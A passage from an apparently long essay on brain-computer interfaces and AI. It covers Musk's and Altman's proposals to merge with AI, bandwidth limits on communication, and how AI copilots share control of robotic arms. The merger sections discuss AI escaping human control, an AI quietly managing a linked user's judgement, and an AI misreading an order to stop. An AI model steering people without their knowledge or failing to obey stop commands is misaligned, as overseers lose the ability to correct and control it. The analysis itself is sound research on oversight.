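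The diner needs to know about the payment. She already hears the voice, so making the glasses more noticeable wouldn't protect her. Wheeler's remedy works for errors that a user could recognise if she were paying attention, but she can learn that somebody else has an interest in her choice only if the company discloses it or an outsider investigates.

### Regulating the person and the AI together

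In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that changing the interface is not enough. Once an AI influences what a person attends to and which options she considers, they argue, designers have to make the person and the AI safe as a single system. Much AI safety research instead treats the AI as an outside agent that people have to constrain. In their approach, which they call cognitive co-regulation, the person keeps responsibility for goals, values and the interpretation of context, the AI contributes pattern recognition and large-scale computation, and each constrains the other. They regard neurofeedback, such as learning to suppress one's alpha waves by watching them on a monitor, as an existing example.

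Supporters of keeping learned tools noticeable want systems that show where information came from and how uncertain it is, let people compare sources, and prompt them to verify the information when the stakes are high. They accept that people may lose some skills, since writing and calculation also changed which skills people needed, but they object to people handing over judgement without agreed boundaries or checks.

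Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the existing engineering solution, which is to choose a suitable level of automation and keep the operator's trust in line with its reliability, stops working when the tool changes the habits of thought that the operator would use to supervise it. That is plausible, but they admit that nobody has directly validated their framework, and they developed it mainly with chatbots in mind. They also draw on the theory of "System 0", which holds that AI shapes people's thinking before conscious deliberation begins. If so, their own remedies would be weaker, because a prompt to verify comes after much of the influence has happened.

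They suggest measuring the coupling by how much information a person's decisions and the AI's carry about each other over repeated use. This measure would be hard to interpret for a BCI, because a close match could mean either that the decoder works well or that the user always gives in to her copilot. Researchers would need to know which was following the other. They also suggest measuring how far people's answers differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions, which is more useful here.

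### What noticing costs

People who want tools to go unnoticed can reply that noticing them takes effort. The trolley device slowed shoppers down, which hardly matters in a supermarket. But if a BCI user had to confirm every word she wrote, and each confirmation took two seconds, a 200-word message would take her nearly seven minutes longer. She would also have to confirm each word through the same decoder that might have misread her. Someone whose illness leaves her a few good hours a day might write much less with such a safeguard.

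Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, make a related complaint about chatbots. Companies add disclaimers and reset long conversations, partly to discourage people from treating chatbots as human. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that the burden falls most heavily on neurodivergent users and people in crisis, many of whom already know what a chatbot is. They distinguish warning people about what a product does, which is normal, from correcting people's interpretation of their own experience, which needs much more justification than institutions usually give. That standard would allow a cursor that changes colour when the copilot is active, but not a recurring message that the movement isn't really the user's own.

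Another reply is that people trust their own brains without checking them. Wheeler makes this point in arguing that smart tools can become transparent in use, since people are unaware of much of the categorising and reasoning their brains do. If that is acceptable, it seems unfair to demand more of a decoder. Brains do make many mistakes that their owners never notice, but a company can change a decoder overnight for everyone who uses it, and may have commercial reasons to do so. This is a reason to tell users when a decoder has changed and why, which doesn't require them to monitor every movement.

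### Evidence that would decide between the two sides

Experiments could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could give practised users a copilot that makes planned mistakes, either in an unobtrusive version or in one that marks its interventions, and compare how many mistakes users catch, how fast they work and how tired they get. Some of the mistakes should produce plausible results, because people easily notice obvious ones, such as a cursor flying off the screen.

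If people caught as many mistakes with the unobtrusive version as with the marked one, Wheeler's case would be much weaker for devices of that kind. If the marking helped, users could still reasonably disagree about whether it was worth the time. People might also miss most of the plausible mistakes even with the marking. Then neither side could rely on the user to catch them, and someone else would have to do the checking, for example by comparing logs of her signals, the copilot's commands and her later corrections.

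Detecting gradual harms would take longer studies that periodically test people without the copilot and track whether their choices drift towards the ones it favours. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds it mixed. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI, down from 28.4% before its introduction. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' skills, though pupils using a calculator still decide what to calculate.

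Aviation may be a better comparison, because pilots, like BCI users, share control with a machine while they steer. Automation has left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and diagnose failures. If the same happens to BCI users who steer with an AI copilot every day, testing how well they steer without it would not detect the loss. Researchers would also have to test how well users can still tell when the copilot is wrong.

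## The case for merging with AI to keep control of it, and the case against

Clark and Wheeler disagree about how noticeable a tool should be, but both expect people to keep directing their tools. Elon Musk doubts that people will be able to direct AI for long. Neuralink, which he founded in 2016, runs medical trials, but its long-term goal is to link people to AI closely enough to keep some human control over it.

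### What Musk, Altman and OpenAI propose

In 2017, Musk gave his reasons for merging with AI in interviews with Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. He expected AI to become far more intelligent than people, and thought a small group might then monopolise it or it might escape human control. That would leave people useless or, in what he called a good outcome, living like house cats. He blamed the danger partly on how slowly people communicate with computers, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. He argued that if people take too long to talk to, "the AI is just going to go by itself", and that the more separate it is, the more likely it is to turn on them.

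Musk's remedy was a link between brain and AI fast enough to make the AI another layer of the person's mind. The AI would work with the cortex, where most thinking happens, as the cortex already works with the limbic system, the source of feelings such as hunger and anger. He wanted billions of people to have such links and decide the future together. When Urban pointed out that computers would still think much faster than linked people, Musk agreed, but said more bandwidth was "directionally correct".

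Ma (2024) reports that in August 2024 Musk still gave symbiosis with AI as Neuralink's long-term goal. In a more cautious statement quoted by Teslarati, he said a high-bandwidth interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem".

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for merging without relying on bandwidth. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it could put people and AI on one team. He used "merge" to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and thought that phones and social media had already started the process. He still held this view in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar reported.

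Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. The start-up was announced on 15 January 2026 with funding from OpenAI, which he runs, and other investors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the funding round at about $250 million.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the statement that accompanied the deal, makes a more modest case than either man's. OpenAI argues that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly, and it expects BCIs to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. The statement doesn't mention keeping control of AI, which is sensible because a BCI could be a very good product without helping anyone control a superintelligent machine. Musk's case that it would help holds only if slow output is what limits people's control and the person linked to the AI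 is the one giving the orders.

### How fast people can communicate

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) compared the speed of human activities by measuring, in bits, how many possible actions a person chooses among each second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one thing from about a million.

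An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, and a word has about five characters:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard she hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

People are not much faster at tasks that need little movement, which suggests that a typist's fingers are not what limits her speed. Speaking at a comfortable pace for an audience conveys about 13 bits per second, only slightly more than typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a recent record holder memorised one in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long memorising the cube as turning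 it, which suggests that their hands are not the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of a Neuralink implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. Their table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. The figure also leaves out much of what the nervous system does. Zimmer (2024) quotes the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, who says that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate. But he finds the case for a low rate in conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and those tasks include telling an AI what to do.

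*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) identifies a more serious gap. All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans that never leaves the brain. Jiang doubts that this stream is much faster, because a person can produce complicated behaviour from few decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides to turn one face, then relies on practised movements, touch and the cube's mechanism to complete the turn. Nobody has measured the stream, if it exists. Even a link that let people communicate at 50 bits per second, the highest rate in the table, would be only five times as fast as typing, while Musk was hoping for orders of magnitude.

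Musk has also cited a much lower figure. Muskwiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, an unofficial collection of his remarks, quotes him as saying in 2024 that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day. That is fewer than 86,400 bits a day, which a fast typist could send in under two and a half hours. The average is low mainly because people spend most of the day not sending anything, and a faster link wouldn't give them more to say.

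### What BCIs have achieved so far

The fastest published BCIs for language decode attempted speech. One reached 78 words a minute, but Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* gives its median word error rate as 25%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person meant to say. Another system let Pat Bennett, who has ALS, communicate at 62 words a minute. UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute* reports an error rate of 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word one. At the higher rate, a 100-word instruction to an AI would contain about 24 mistakes.

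Typing is slower and far more accurate. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis attempted finger movements on an imagined keyboard, and a language model helped turn the decoded letters into sentences. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute, with an error rate of 1.6% according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). By Zheng and Meister's method, 22 words a minute is just under 2 bits per second, and 78 words a minute would be 6.5 bits per second if every word were right.

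The best evidence from daily life concerns Casey Harrell, who has ALS and talks to his family and colleagues through an implant. He averaged about 56 words a minute over 1.9 million words and nearly two years, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). That is a large gain for someone who can't otherwise make himself understood, but a healthy person would communicate more slowly through the implant than by talking, since conversation runs at roughly 160 words a minute.

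Devices that don't need surgery are further behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured how quickly and accurately people could point at targets. They achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with the BCI. Pointing rates depend on the distance and size of the targets, so they aren't strictly comparable with rates for text. The same is true of the 8 bits per second that Neuralink claimed for Noland Arbaugh's cursor control in 2024.

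The highest reported data rates come from animals. Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits per second in sheep, which it measured by playing tones to them and decoding from their brain activity which tones they had heard. This is a useful test of an implant, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate. Jiang distinguishes what a person can confirm as her own expression from the signals an interface can record and the brain states a decoder can recognise. A better implant might detect a word she considered and rejected, and she would then have to stop it from being sent.

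High-capacity implants could still be useful. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, compares them to speed cameras, which need a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate contains only a few characters. His *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* accepts that people's minds may be slower than their bodies. He wants high data rates mainly for experience and agency, because a blind person may want to see her children's faces and not just hear them described. His concession carries some weight because he sells high-capacity implants and would benefit if people believed that they speed up thought.

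### Sending an instruction and checking the result

Even a perfect link would save little time if people spend most of their time reading what the AI has done. Suppose a user writes a 100-word instruction to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, and the agent sends back a 5,000-word report. At five bits a word, the instruction is 500 bits and the report 25,000. Zheng and Meister put typing at 10 bits per second and reading at 28 to 45. At those rates, the instruction takes 50 seconds to type and the report takes about 9 to 15 minutes to read.

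Typing the instruction: 500 ÷ 10 = 50 seconds

Reading the report: 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 556 seconds, or 25,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 893 seconds

The user spends about 10 to 16 minutes on the whole exchange. A link that sent her instruction instantly would save her 50 seconds, or 5 to 8% of that time. Harrell would take about 107 seconds to send the same instruction at his average speed, so the link would save him 11 to 16% of his time.

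These reading times overstate the link's benefit, because they assume that the user reads 340 to 540 words a minute and checks nothing. If she also spends three minutes checking each of ten claims in the report, she adds half an hour, and the instant link saves her about 2% of her time. The imbalance is greater when an agent asks for permission. If it asks to delete a folder, she can answer with one keystroke, but first she has to find out what is in it.

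A fast link would help much more with tasks that need a lot of input and little reading, such as steering a robotic arm, than with overseeing an AI, which is mostly reading. People could replace some of that reading with other checks, such as running a program to see whether it works, but they would still have to understand the result.

Musk could answer that the link would speed up reading too, since he also expects computers to send information back into the brain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, argued that sending in more data wouldn't make people think or learn much faster unless the rest of the brain improved as well. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is specialised for making sense of them. He also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from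 devices outside the body, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain.

Jiang reaches a similar conclusion about physical skills. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, so copying a pattern of activity from her cortex into someone else's wouldn't make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts directly into memory. That would change the calculation, but the user would have the report in her memory without having judged whether it was true.

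### Whether the linked person would be in control

Suppose a weak Go player has a perfect link to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat champion players. She can veto any move it proposes, but she doesn't know which moves are bad, so if she wants to win she will approve them all. She can still decide whether to play and when to stop. Those decisions take very few bits to send, and they give her control only because AlphaGo does what she tells it. The hard part of controlling a more capable AI is making sure it will obey such decisions, and a faster link doesn't ensure that.

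Musk would reply that the AI won't need to obey its user because it will be part of her. His comparison with the cortex and the limbic system is less reassuring than he intends. Someone on a diet uses her reason to overrule her hunger. If the AI relates to her reason as her reason relates to her hunger, her considered judgement will be one more urge for the cleverer AI to manage. Her cortex and limbic system also live and die together, which isn't true of a person and an AI on a company's servers.

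Altman's argument has a similar gap. Connecting an AI to people's brains won't obviously make it care about their well-being, and if it already cares, there is much less conflict to prevent. An AI that depended on human brains would have a reason to keep them healthy, but it would depend on them only if they supplied something it couldn't get more easily elsewhere, and at 10 bits per second they might not.

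Musk's argument for spreading AI widely is stronger. If many people command capable systems, they have a better chance of resisting a dictator or an AI that has gone wrong, whether or not their own systems feel like part of them. But chatbots already spread access to AI without surgery. Brain implants could concentrate power if most of them ran through the same few companies, because one bad update would reach everybody at once and leave few people outside the system to notice.

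The link would also let the AI influence the user. MIT Technology Review compared Musk's idea to having Google's search suggestions appear inside someone's head, and such suggestions affect what people search for. Altman admitted in *The Merge* that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms pushed him to do, even though they could reach him only through a screen. He offered this as evidence that the merge had begun, but it is also a reason to worry about whether the user or the AI would be in control.

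If the merger worked as Musk hopes, this influence would be hard to detect. Urban explains that when the AI solved a problem, the user would think she had solved it herself. Wheeler feared that people would adopt a machine's judgements without noticing, which is the experience the merger is meant to create. A user who can't tell the AI's ideas from her own can't give them the extra scrutiny that control requires.

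Even the user's commands would pass through AI before taking effect. OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to rely on AI operating systems that interpret intent and work with limited and noisy signals. If such a system misinterprets an order to stop, the user loses control when she most needs it. A separate switch that cuts the power would be slower than a mental command, but it wouldn't depend on the system she was trying to stop.

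People who favour merging can reply that the alternatives are worse. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that enforcing limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that it is hard to see how humanity keeps its grasp on the world without fusing people and machines. Musk likewise asked Urban why anyone would pursue anything other than more bandwidth. But the same effort could go into tools that help people check an AI's work, since the calculation suggests that checking takes most of the time.

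Timing is another problem for Musk's plan. He told Urban that the merged interface needed to arrive before digital superintelligence had developed too far, and that people without disabilities could be using the technology in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. By late 2026, only patients had the newest implants, and AI had advanced much faster than the interface.

### Who would remain after a merger

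In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who merged with AI would survive. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced parts of a woman's brain with chips. If a person is a pattern of information, she might survive, although a copy of the pattern would then seem to have an equal claim to be her. If she is her living brain, she would die at some point, and something with her memories would carry on. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Schneider thinks people should be very cautious about risking their lives on either one.

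Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes a related objection about the whole species, arguing that even Altman's best case would end humanity. This is too strong a criticism of some things he calls a merge, such as befriending a chatbot, which would not make people extinct. The objection is stronger against the radical versions, in which people become something else to keep up with AI.

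Schneider's worry doesn't apply to Harrell's implant, which reads his attempts to speak without changing who he is. But an implant like that doesn't change its user's judgement either, so the user can't evaluate a superior AI any better than before. To answer Bostrom's objection, engineers would have to change how the user thinks, and the more they changed, the less clear it would be that the same person had kept control. Moderate enhancements might avoid this problem, as education does, but nobody has shown that they would be enough.

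### Brain data for alignment research

Neurotechnology might also make AI safer by helping researchers with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want. Patrick Mineault and colleagues reviewed several such ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). One is to train AI systems partly on recordings of brain activity, in the hope that they will represent the world more as people do. Another is to study how the brain produces motives such as concern for others, so that engineers could build something similar.

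Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rating contains little information. Two people might both approve of an answer, one because it is true and the other because it is flattering. If brain recordings could distinguish these reasons, a developer could reward the AI only for being truthful. Volunteers could provide the recordings in a scanner, so human control would not depend on the speed of a brain-computer link.

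It is much less clear that the recordings would reveal anyone's values. Most of the implants described so far record from areas that control movement or speech, in a small number of people who volunteered for medical reasons. Scanners can record from other areas and other people, but Jiang points out that a classifier may identify a preference before it becomes a position the person is willing to express. A smoker who is trying to quit may have brain activity that shows a strong craving for a cigarette, but she wants an AI to respect her decision to stop. A company could also use a good model of her cravings to sell her cigarettes.

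Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model, one with brain data and one without, and comparing how well each predicts the choices people stand by after thinking them over. If the brain data made no difference, the developers would have lost some money, but the volunteers' brains would be unchanged.

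## How much of an assisted movement is the user's

Clark, Wheeler and Musk all want people to direct their tools, but an AI copilot makes it hard to tell whether they do. When a user picks up a cup with a robotic arm, part of the movement comes from her brain signals and part from the copilot, a program that predicts which cup she wants. If the prediction is right, she gets the cup however much of the movement came from her signals.

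Combining human and machine control is older than BCIs. In 1963 the engineer Goertz proposed manipulators for handling radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise. BCI users have more to gain from such help than someone with a good joystick, because BCI signals are noisier.

### Guessing the goal

Suppose a robotic hand has one cup to its left and one to its right, and the user wants the left one. The copilot's camera shows that the right cup is full, and she has usually taken the full one before. The copilot therefore starts with prior odds, set before she sends any signal, of 4 to 1 in favour of the right cup.

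The decoder then supplies readings of her brain activity. Each reading is twice as likely to occur if she wants the left cup as if she wants the right. By Bayes' rule, the copilot multiplies its odds by this evidence once for every reading:

| Readings so far | Odds, right to left | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 4/5 |
| One | 4 to 2 | 2/3 |
| Two | 4 to 4 | 1/2 |
| Three | 4 to 8 | 1/3 |

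The copilot favours the cup she wants only after three readings that support it. The multiplication also assumes that the readings are independent. Two readings taken a few hundredths of a second apart may share the same noise, and a copilot that treats them as independent will become too confident.

To measure the evidence, the copilot needs a model of how people move when they want something. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people tend to take efficient routes. For each goal, the robot compares the cheapest complete route that includes the user's path so far with the cheapest direct route from her starting point. The difference is the detour she would be making if she had that goal, and in the simplest version the probability falls exponentially with its length:

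evidence for a goal = e^(−detour)

If her path so far is a detour of 1.0 units if she is reaching for the right cup but only 0.3 if she is reaching for the left, the evidence favours the left cup by a factor of e^0.7, or about 2 to 1.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this method on recorded movements and found that it identified the right object for more of each movement than picking the nearest object did. But it can pick the wrong object when people don't take efficient routes. Some of their participants moved the robot one joint at a time, and a noisy decoder may take a BCI user's movement off the direct route to her goal.

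### Blending the two commands

Once the copilot has a goal, it works out its own command and combines it with the user's. The standard formula is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a) u_user + a u_machine

Here u is the command the arm receives, and a is the machine's share, from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control). Let −1 mean full speed to the left and +1 full speed to the right. After the first reading, the copilot still favours the right cup and commands +1. The user's decoded command is −0.5. If a is 0.6, then

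u = 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4

and the arm moves right, away from the cup she wants. Trying harder won't turn it round, because even a command of −1 would leave the arm moving right at +0.2. She has to change the copilot's guess. After the third reading it switches to −1, and the same −0.5 from her now produces −0.8, so the arm heads left faster than she asked.

Only a quarter of that speed comes from her own command, but she alone chose the left cup, since the camera and her habits both pointed to the right one. If she had wanted the right cup, the arm would have gone there even with her electrodes unplugged. The number a therefore measures how the speed was divided between her and the machine, and is of little use in determining who made the choice.

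Dragan and Srinivasa propose that a robot's share of control should rise with its confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. They compared two assistance policies based on this idea. Under the timid one, the robot's share levelled off before it reached full control. Under the aggressive one, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used body movements to make a robotic arm grasp one of two objects, and the researchers made the robot's first prediction wrong in half of the tasks.

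In an experiment where tasks took 28 seconds on average, a wrong guess by the robot added about 30 seconds. Aggressive help did well on hard tasks when the guess was right, but badly whenever it was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help would save time overall only if the robot guessed wrong less than 16% of the time. Most participants preferred whichever kind of help was faster, but on easy tasks some chose the slightly slower timid help because they felt more in control.

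These users could correct a wrong guess by moving their arms the other way, which is much easier than producing a clear brain signal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that the machine's share should depend on its confidence in the user as well as in itself. This is difficult for a BCI because the person with the weakest signal needs the most help but is also the least able to resist help she doesn't want.

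The measure of confidence can make this worse. In the experiment, confidence rose as the user's input came closer to the predicted object. If a designer used the same measure for an arm whose velocity the user controls, the copilot's own push would move the hand closer to the predicted cup and so raise the copilot's confidence in its prediction.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Many copilots wait until one goal is likely enough and then help with that goal alone. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) describes a way for the machine to help while several goals are still possible. The method treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting when something important is hidden, in this case the user's goal. Solving such a model exactly is usually impractical, so the program approximates the solution.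 It scores how well each movement would serve each possible goal. It then averages each movement's scores across the goals, giving more weight to the likelier ones, and chooses the movement with the highest average.

After the second reading in the cup example, a copilot that waits until one cup is clearly more likely does nothing. Javdani and colleagues' method moves the hand forward, because both cups are in front of it and moving forward helps her reach either one. Being unsure is therefore less of a problem, but the prior odds still affect the assistance. Before the first reading, the method's average would put four times as much weight on the right cup.

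Newer copilots often contain neural networks that have learned from demonstrations or practice. The user's signal may be one of many inputs, along with camera images and the position of the arm, and there may be no separate number like a to look up. In that case, the only way to find out how much the user contributes is to vary an input and see how the movement changes.

### Why a high success rate isn't enough

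Researchers usually judge a copilot by how often people complete a task with it. The example of the two cups shows how misleading this can be. So far all three readings have pointed to the correct cup, but a reading that favours the correct cup 2 to 1 will point to the wrong one a third of the time. Suppose the user wants the right-hand cup four times out of five, which is also the probability the copilot starts with, and the copilot chooses after three readings. The table compares three ways of making that choice.

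| How the copilot chooses | Success when she wants the right cup | Success when she wants the left cup | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds only, ignoring her signal | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Her signal only | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Prior odds and her signal | 96% | 30% | 83% |

The copilot that uses both has the best overall score. But when the user wants the left cup, it gives her the wrong one 70% of the time, because it chooses left only when all three readings point left. Even the copilot that doesn't use her signal scores higher overall than the one that uses only her signal.

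Prior odds can still be useful. Someone who nearly always wants the full cup may be glad to get it sooner, and the copilot can make fewer mistakes on unusual requests by waiting for more readings. With seven readings, she would get the left cup 57% of the time. It would also be reasonable to rely less on habit when a mistake could do harm, as with two medicine bottles. But a designer who looks only at the overall score won't see that there is a choice to make.

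### The UCLA copilots

In 2025, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on two copilots for a scalp BCI. Four people wore an EEG cap, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. The neural network and Kalman filter described earlier decoded their brain signals. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) explains that the AI system used a camera and the decoded movements to infer what participants wanted, without tracking their eyes.

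One copilot helped participants move a cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the paralysed participant performed 3.9 times better with the copilot than without it, and the others 2.1 times better. The second copilot used visual input to help participants use a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions. The paralysed participant finished this task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete it without the copilot.

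Making an impossible task possible without surgery is a substantial benefit, but the factor of 3.9 doesn't show that the participant did only about a quarter of the work. Choosing one of eight targets takes only three bits of information. Steering to the target and holding still takes much more control, and a copilot could supply most of that without making any choices for the user. It could also raise the score by steering to a target the user hadn't clearly indicated. Most people would happily let a copilot steady their movements but might object if it chose the target, and a single performance score doesn't separate these two kinds of help.

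The study also provides little evidence about people who can't move their arms, since the one participant with paralysis had lost the use of his legs.

### Three levels of help in a simulated kitchen

Researchers at the Tokyo company Araya compared different amounts of help in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026). Thirty healthy adults worked in 15 pairs, with each person responsible for a robot in a simulated kitchen. A pair succeeded if both people had the right meal and drink in front of them within ten minutes.

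With assisted teleoperation, participants steered the robot by looking at parts of the screen. With shared autonomy, they looked at a place in the kitchen and the robot drove there by itself. In both conditions, they chose an object by looking at it, then imagined a movement to tell the robot whether to pick it up or put it down. With full automation, they imagined a movement to choose between two drinks and then between two meals, and the robot did everything else.

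| Level of help | Pairs that succeeded | Average time to finish | Average interaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted teleoperation | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 483 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Shared autonomy | 12 of 15 (80%) | 425 seconds | 143 seconds |
| Full automation | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | 151 seconds | 17 seconds |

Participants rated full automation as clearly the least work and the easiest to use. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the other two levels of help. Their ratings of how much they felt in control varied with the level of help, but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference was between shared autonomy and full automation, with participants rating themselves more in control under shared autonomy (p = 0.065).

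Shared autonomy's lead in success is two pairs, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison also isn't clean, because people chose objects with an eye tracker under shared autonomy and with EEG under full automation. The researchers acknowledge that full automation might have done better with the eye tracker. Full automation never ran out of time, so its five failures must have been wrong deliveries. This suggests that how people chose objects mattered more than how much the robot did.

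In offline tests, the EEG decoder told the two imagined movements apart only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Under full automation, each pair had to make four choices. If each choice had been right 59% of the time, all four would have been right in about 12% of trials (0.59⁴), or roughly two of the 15 pairs, but ten pairs succeeded. The robot acted only after decoding the same answer three times in a row, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the offline accuracy is evidently a poor guide to what happened in use.

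Under shared autonomy, a bad decoder might have made little difference. An empty-handed robot given random commands to pick up or put down a dish would soon have picked it up, because the system ignored impossible commands, such as putting down a dish the robot wasn't holding. A participant whose EEG signal contained no information could therefore have served the right meal, as long as she looked at the right things. She would still have chosen the meal, but the system would have detected her choice from her gaze, and the trial would have counted as a success for a brain-robot interface.

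### Separating the choice from the movement

A task gives clearer evidence when the robot can't infer the goal on its own. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directed a simulated robotic arm using recordings of neurons in monkeys' motor areas, made while the animals reached in different directions. Three coloured cubes lay in three of seven possible directions, and the arm had to lift the one in the direction the monkey had reached.

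The arm's control program learned by imitating demonstrations, which included every layout three times, once with each cube as the target. The camera images alone therefore gave the program only a one-in-three chance of choosing the right cube. It read the neural signal once, at the start, and then moved the arm using only the cameras and joint positions.

In the first 30 test scenes, the arm lifted the correct cube 27 times and never lifted a wrong one. Li and colleagues then kept each scene the same but swapped in a neural recording from a reach in another direction. The arm no longer lifted the original target in any scene. In 14 scenes there was no cube in the new direction, so the arm could not succeed. In the other 16, it lifted the cube in the new direction 13 times and lifted nothing three times. This is strong evidence that the neural signal determined which cube the arm reached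 for.

Scoring the choice separately from the grasp also showed where improvements came from. One version of the program received only a label for the decoded direction, while another received a 128-number summary of the neural activity. Over 132 scenes, the version with the label lifted the correct cube 69% of the time and the version with the summary 81%. Neither ever lifted a wrong cube, so the summary improved the program's grasping but not how well it followed the animal's choice.

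The details of the monkey's brain activity during a particular reach made no measurable difference to how well the program performed. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the 128 numbers from each reach with the average for that direction, which removed anything particular to the reach. The program lifted 83 cubes in 102 scenes with the averages, compared with 80 with the original numbers. The richer signal's format suited the program, but the test gave no evidence that the signal helped by carrying more of the monkey's intention.

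Nobody was using the arm in this study. The monkeys had made their reaches in earlier experiments and never saw the robot, so they couldn't correct it. A person using such a system would choose which cube the arm went for but have no control over how it got there. Because the program reads the signal only once, she couldn't switch cubes partway through, and a misreading would last for the whole attempt. Li and colleagues say the next step is testing people who can change their intention during a movement. They also still need to compare the system with an ordinary decoder, which the user steers throughout.

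In one recording, the arm completed 20 of 30 grasps using only half a second of brain activity from before the monkey got the signal to move. Li and colleagues suggest that an interface could act as soon as an intention forms. That would help people who can't make overt movements, but the monkey already knew its target and was only waiting for the signal. An arm that responded at the first sign of preparation could reach for a cup that its user had considered and decided against.

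### Tests with real users

Researchers can adapt this approach to people by recording a user's decoded signals and replaying them with different amounts of help. If the arm goes for the left cup at every setting, her signal determines the choice. If the arm changes cups when the copilot's prior odds change, the copilot determines the choice at least some of the time. Researchers can also keep the help the same and replace her signal with noise. In the cup example, the arm would still pick the right cup nearly every time, and a real user would have to beat that success rate. Researchers would then need to check the result while she controls the arm.

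In live tests, the most informative trials are those in which the user wants something the copilot rates as unlikely. Researchers could draw her goal at random, keep it from the copilot and report results for likely and unlikely goals separately. A task with equally likely targets, such as the one with the cubes, can't show whether the copilot steers toward the user's usual choice instead of her current goal, because she has no usual choice. At home, the copilot could draw on months of her past choices.

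Counting how often users override the copilot is also useful if they can do so reliably. Araya's participants could clench their jaws to cancel a misread instruction, and the system recognised a clench 96% of the time in tests. Dragan and Srinivasa's participants pushed back against a robot that was heading for the wrong object, which appears in the data as a difference between the movement the robot planned and the one the arm made. But a low count can mean that the copilot was usually right, that the user had given up resisting or that she hadn't noticed she wasn't in control. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's motion without realising this. Researchers should therefore count overrides on trials where they know the copilot guessed wrong.

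None of this requires a large trial. In the cup example, using both the prior odds and the user's signal cut success with the left cup from 74% to 30%. In 20 attempts, that is a drop from about 15 successes to six, which a single participant could show in one session.

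## Whether users can tell which actions were theirs

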